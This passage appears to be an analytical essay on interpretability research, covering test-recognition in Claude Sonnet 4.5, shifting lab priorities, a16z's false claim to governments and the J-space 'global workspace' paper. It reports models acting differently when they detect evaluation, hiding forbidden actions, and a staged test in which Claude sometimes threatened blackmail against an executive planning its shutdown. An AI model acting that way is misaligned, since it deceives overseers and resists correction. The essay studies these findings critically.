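Such a case arrived within two months. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation" from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Interpretability therefore helped with a safety task on which ordinary testing had failed, provided the intervention did not itself cause the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) uses the episode as its leading example. The episode is awkward for SAEs, because the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not beat it.

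Anthropic has since published the kind of comparison that Casper asked for, but with a different tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The description replaces the SAE's list of feature strengths. On an automated test in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This result meets Casper's standard for one task, but it can't show that the SAEs of 2024 were useful.

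### Amodei's forecast and two changes of direction

In April 2025, between DeepMind's negative results and Potts's defence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "The Urgency of Interpretability". He thought researchers were on the verge of a breakthrough and described the aim as an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He said he would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years, but worried that AI might advance too fast for that to be in time. Anthropic also set a nearer goal, for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The five-to-ten-year bet can't be settled before 2030, so it is too early to call it a failed prediction.

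DeepMind's team was much less hopeful about the usual route there. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which appeared in December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues wrote that they had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering of neural networks and would work on problems where they could measure success. They gave several reasons:

- They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, their own included.
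- SAEs still reconstructed activations with significant error, which showed no sign of going away.
- Most techniques struggled with large models that act as agents and reason at length.
- Newer models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating directly, such as recognising tests.

Google DeepMind's researchers also criticized how they had spent much of 2024. They had improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing how much a given improvement mattered, and learned far more once they tried SAEs on actual tasks. They now recommend starting with the simplest method and inventing something new only when it fails. They reduced their work on SAEs because they thought the field had invested too much in them, "not because we thought the technique was useless", and they still considered SAEs a powerful tool for discovery. They did not rule out that the ambitious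 approach would eventually work.

This is compatible with Amodei's bet, since a reliable diagnosis may not require a complete account of the network. The disagreement is about how to reach such a diagnosis. Some readers of DeepMind's post thought the team was giving up too much, arguing that demanding results within a few years would have discouraged many great scientific discoveries.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason Lindsey gave is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read a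 model's written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems silently. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

Neither team retracted an earlier result, so these two announcements are not confessions. DeepMind criticized how it had measured progress, which is a different fault from overclaiming. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern how models behave in 2026, which nobody could have taken into account when announcing results in 2023.

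## How the research is presented to the public, and who answers for misreadings

In early November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a letter to President Biden about AI regulation. The firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often call AI models "black boxes" whose logic nobody can follow, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". That claim was false. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this. Two signatories, the a16z partner Martin Casado and the programmer John Carmack, later admitted that the claim was wrong, and Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter.

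The firm made the same claim to the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee during its inquiry into large language models. In *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, a16z argued for open-source AI and warned that "overbearing regulations" could cause the West to lose its lead. A solution to the black-box problem would have helped that argument, since opacity is one of the main reasons people give for regulating AI.

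In a May 2024 post, Casper partly blamed Anthropic for the claim in a16z's memo, writing that the way the company presents its interpretability work "seems to have led" to it. One commenter called this unfair, because Anthropic's researchers had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. Another thought a16z had lied to governments, not been misled by Anthropic's hype. Casper accepted most of these objections, but still expected broad claims like those in the Sonnet paper to contribute to the misconception.

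The dates are a problem for both sides. The Sonnet paper appeared six months after the letter to Biden, so it can't have influenced the letter. The commenter's evidence of Anthropic's caution was also from May 2024. The only relevant Anthropic release before the letter was from October 2023, in which the company described the next obstacle as "engineering rather than science". A hurried reader might have taken this to mean that the science was finished. But a16z didn't name any research, and nothing in Anthropic's paper supports the firm's further claim that the advances ensure "the integrity of open-source code models". The date of the UK version is less certain. The committee's call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, but *If Anyone Builds It* puts a16z's statement to Parliament after the letter to Biden.

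The timing would have allowed a16z to rely on Anthropic's work, but there is no evidence that it did. There is also little sign that a16z's claim persuaded anyone in Parliament. Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries* reports that in May 2024 a different committee, in the House of Commons, still described the black box as perhaps the most far-reaching challenge of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has since told the public the opposite of what a16z wrote. He wrote in a 2025 essay, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*, that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

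A reasonable rule is that authors are responsible for a misreading if their wording made it likely and a small change would have prevented it. By that rule, a16z is responsible for the misreading in its memo, because the October 2023 paper describes a one-layer network and includes a warning of "enormous uncertainty" about larger ones.

### Safety washing

Safety washing means presenting work as a contribution to safety mainly for the reputation this brings. Casper had started to wonder whether safety washing explained Anthropic's interpretability agenda better than practical safety work did. The accusation is that readers come away with too high an opinion of the company's safety work, and that Anthropic wants this and chooses its research accordingly. Either claim could be true without the other; a sincere team, for example, can still mislead people.

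Casper's evidence is mostly about publicity. He saw Anthropic and its employees promote each release of interpretability research with the same message of groundbreaking progress and more work to do. He also suspected that Anthropic had arranged for a *New York Times* article to appear alongside the Sonnet paper, but granted that the article included useful criticism. In it, Chris Olah said many challenges lay ahead but "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Scientific journals routinely show papers to reporters in advance, so coordinated timing is weak evidence of bad faith. But it means the first account most people read appears before any outside expert has had time to object.

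The charge that Anthropic's main aim was reputation remains unproven, and it's hard to see what published evidence could prove it. A company with that aim would probably hide its limitations and avoid tests that might embarrass it. The Sonnet paper stated plainly that it had not shown the features to be useful for safety, and Anthropic did eventually compare its methods with simpler ones, though it was slow to do so. The sheet for business customers fits the charge best, because it promised an "audit trail" that the research could not yet supply. But that looks like ordinary salesmanship, and it is weak evidence of why the researchers chose their projects.

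Casper also complained that Anthropic doesn't submit this work to peer review. A referee might well have asked for the word "some" in a few places and for a citation of the Google paper on interpretability illusions. But referees don't review company blog posts, social media threads or interviews, where most people learn about the research.

One commenter defended the showmanship, arguing that eye-catching results build excitement about interpretability. This is a real benefit, because a small field needs recruits, and a chatbot made to describe itself as a bridge will interest more students than a table of reconstruction errors. But interpretability is supposed to catch subtle failures that other tests miss. If a company overrates its interpretability tools, it may release a model it would otherwise have held back, which is worse than knowing it has no such tools. Excitement does little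 harm among students, but it can do a lot among people who decide whether a model is safe, and the same announcement reaches both groups.

### The global workspace paper

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic released *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which raised these questions again, this time in connection with consciousness. The paper takes its framework from global workspace theory in neuroscience. The theory holds that many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read.

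The team looked for something similar in Claude with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It starts from the residual stream at some layer $\ell$, a vector $h_\ell$. If one nudges this vector slightly, the final layer's vector changes too, both at that position in the text and at later ones. A Jacobian is the grid of numbers that records how much each output changes for a small change in each input. The team computed Jacobians on a thousand samples of text and averaged them:

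$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the nudge and $t'$ is the position where its effect appears. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one context and leaves the general tendency to produce those tokens.

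This gives each token its own direction at each layer. The J-space is everything one can build by adding a few of these directions with positive weights. In the middle layers, about 25 of them are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, the directions come with labels, but a concept with no single-token name may not show up.

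Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The lens shows "spider" partway through processing, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", Claude answered 6.

The main ablation experiment removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, across a band of layers, while sparing words the model was about to say anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and pull answers from a passage. Its accuracy on questions that need several silent steps fell to near zero under the heaviest ablation. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had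 to hold the intermediate steps internally.

Anthropic's post for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), summarises this by saying that Claude "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions". It describes the experiment as "deleting the J-space entirely", which overstates the removal of ten directions in some of the layers. The post also lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that don't involve the J-space, but in the paper, trivia questions are among the tasks on which the ablated model did much worse than Haiku. These are small slips, but they all make the division between deliberate and automatic thought look cleaner than it was.

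### Which findings need the vocabulary of consciousness

Most of the results survive translation into ordinary language.

| Result | In plain terms | What workspace theory adds |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes 8 to 6 | The model stores an intermediate result, and later steps read it | Very little |
| One swap of "France" for "China" changes the capital, language, continent and currency | Several computations read the same representation | The idea of broadcasting, which suggested the test |
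| Ablation ruins multi-step questions but spares classification | Some tasks depend on these directions far more than others | The expectation that deliberate and automatic processing would come apart |
| A blend of two country names turns into one of them | The model settles on one reading about a third of the way through | The prediction of a sudden switch, called ignition |

In the last and most distinctive experiment, the team filled the gap in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' vectors, then gradually shifted the mixture from one country to the other. In early layers the activations followed the mixture roughly in proportion, but from about layer 38 they stayed near one country or the other and switched at a threshold. The vocabulary of consciousness was useful for thinking up experiments but much less necessary for reporting them.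 This one can be described without mentioning consciousness, though it's doubtful that anyone would have run it without the theory.

Anthropic published outside commentaries with the paper, collected in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one of them, Nanda assessed four claims separately. Nanda was convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens helps find it, and partly convinced that the lens is useful in practice. Nanda had no strong opinion on whether this memory resembles a global workspace, and called that claim the least interesting of the four.

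Nanda's team also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and reported replicating the core claims. Tests with multilingual prompts and typos worked, but tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the team made errors or because the model is weaker. On chains of facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, which would be unexpected if the model were reasoning through that step. Nanda suspected that the questions were too easy.

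### Praise, doubts and headlines

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the modern version of workspace theory, called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They were impressed that the structure had emerged through training rather than design. They also listed differences between Claude and the brain. Looping signals sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a language model's signals pass through its layers once. Human working memory holds three or four items, far fewer than Claude's 25 words, though later analyses suggested that those words express only about six distinct ideas. Claude has no body, and conversations don't change its long-term connections. In their first draft, they objected that the team had not demonstrated ignition. The experiment with blended countries partly answered this objection, but they still consider the demonstration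 incomplete.

Their enthusiasm carries somewhat less weight because the paper supports their own theory. They think that being conscious of something is simply a matter of its entering the workspace, which many philosophers would reject. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two colleagues, who study AI consciousness and moral status, were more guarded about the central claim in their commentary. They found strong evidence that some of Claude's representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but were not yet convinced that these form a unified stream, let alone the kind of workspace the theory describes. Still, they considered the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability had produced.

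In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the lens only measures reportability, meaning how readily an internal state turns into words. If a theory equates consciousness with whatever a system can report, and researchers also use reports to test for consciousness, the test can never contradict the theory's prediction. Hoel thinks such a theory is unfalsifiable and that any case for AI consciousness built on it is empty.

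This objection is strong against the paper as evidence about consciousness, but weaker against it as evidence about Claude. Hoel asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning, but the directions that make a model say "spider" could have differed from those it uses to work out internally how many legs a spider has. Information can also affect behaviour without passing through the J-space. When the team swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude named the wrong language but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

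Hoel's other main complaint concerns the workspace's boundaries. In the paper's clearest figure, Sonnet 4.5's layers fall into three sharp blocks, which the team labels sensory, workspace and motor. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they drew the line between workspace and motor layers "somewhat post-hoc", and that the transitions are more gradual in some models. An early outside analysis of open models, which Hoel cites cautiously, found no such sharp pattern. Nanda's team saw less distinct blocks in Qwen, where the workspace consisted of two or three overlapping bands. Despite this variation, the paper's title refers to "Language Models" in general, repeating the habit of generalising that Casper criticised in 2024. Anthropic's post goes further, saying that a mental workspace "appears to be a general solution that intelligent systems arrive at", though the evidence comes only from humans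 and from language models trained on human-written text.

Gurnee and colleagues explicitly "take no position" on how the functions they studied relate to subjective experience, and they don't claim that Claude reproduces the brain's architecture. Anthropic tells general readers that the experiments "don't show Claude can have experiences". When the team ablated part of Claude's J-space, its descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of an imagined person opening a letter. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, although the first effect alone could be read as a sign that Claude has experiences.

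Within a week, Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, told South African readers of the *Daily Maverick* that "a ghost in the machine finally emerges". On the technology site Tom's Hardware, Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, instead presented the work as a way to understand and oversee models. Journalists could therefore cover the announcement without writing about consciousness. But Anthropic opened it with a paragraph about conscious access in the reader's own brain and wrote throughout of what is on Claude's "mind". The company also clearly expected the question of consciousness, since it gave it its own section. Anthropic bears more of the responsibility for the coverage of consciousness than for a16z's memo.

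The focus on consciousness may also have drawn attention away from a more practical finding. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude wrote anything, and when the team removed the directions for such words, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. An article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026), argues that the consciousness story overshadowed this result, and that Anthropic preferred the story because an inner life sets a product apart. This argument resembles the charge of safety washing and has the same weakness, because showing that a company benefits from a framing doesn't show why it chose it. Anthropic also didn't hide the result, and called it concerning in the announcement. Nanda thought the effect was probably real but confounded,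 because removing those directions may also just stop the model from writing that the scenario is fake.

### What better practice would cost

Anthropic labels some of its writing, such as the *Circuits Updates*, as preliminary, which lets researchers share failures that would never appear in a paper. But a journalist or lobbyist can quote a sentence without the label, and a team that gets used to the format may start putting important claims there to avoid defending them.

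Outside commentary does some of what peer review does, but critics still resent the lack of peer review. *J-Space* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog La Máquina de Von Neumann, complains that everything AI companies publish bypasses it. In this case, inviting commentary got Anthropic new experiments and a partial replication, and readers could see the objections on the day of release. But the process took several rounds of correspondence before publication, which made the commentators less independent, since Dehaene and Naccache were discussing a paper they had helped to change. Anthropic also chose the commentators, and few people who saw a headline about ghosts will have read the commentaries.

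Registering predictions would address the complaint about boundaries drawn after the fact. Before running the lens on its next model, Anthropic could publish the layers where it expects the workspace to begin and end, and what result would count against the theory. The paper already contains one such prediction, that models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. But exploratory research seldom goes to plan. Gurnee and colleagues were looking for representations that Claude could put into words, and were surprised to find that it also reasons with them. A team that only tested registered predictions might have stopped after finding the representations.

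The easiest remedy is to write with the most likely misreading in mind. Anthropic did some of this in the introduction to its workspace announcement, where it stated that the results don't settle whether Claude is conscious or feels anything. It could have gone further by moving that sentence to the opening paragraph, beside the comparison with the reader's brain, and by naming the models in the paper's title. It could also have given similar prominence to the authors' admission that reading the J-space is not enough to monitor a model, because well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space. Some readers would lose interest, and if every release began with the same warnings, people would learn to skip them. Careful wording also won't deter a reader who doesn't care what the authors meant. No wording in the October 2023 paper would have stopped a16z from telling two governments that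 somebody had solved the problem.
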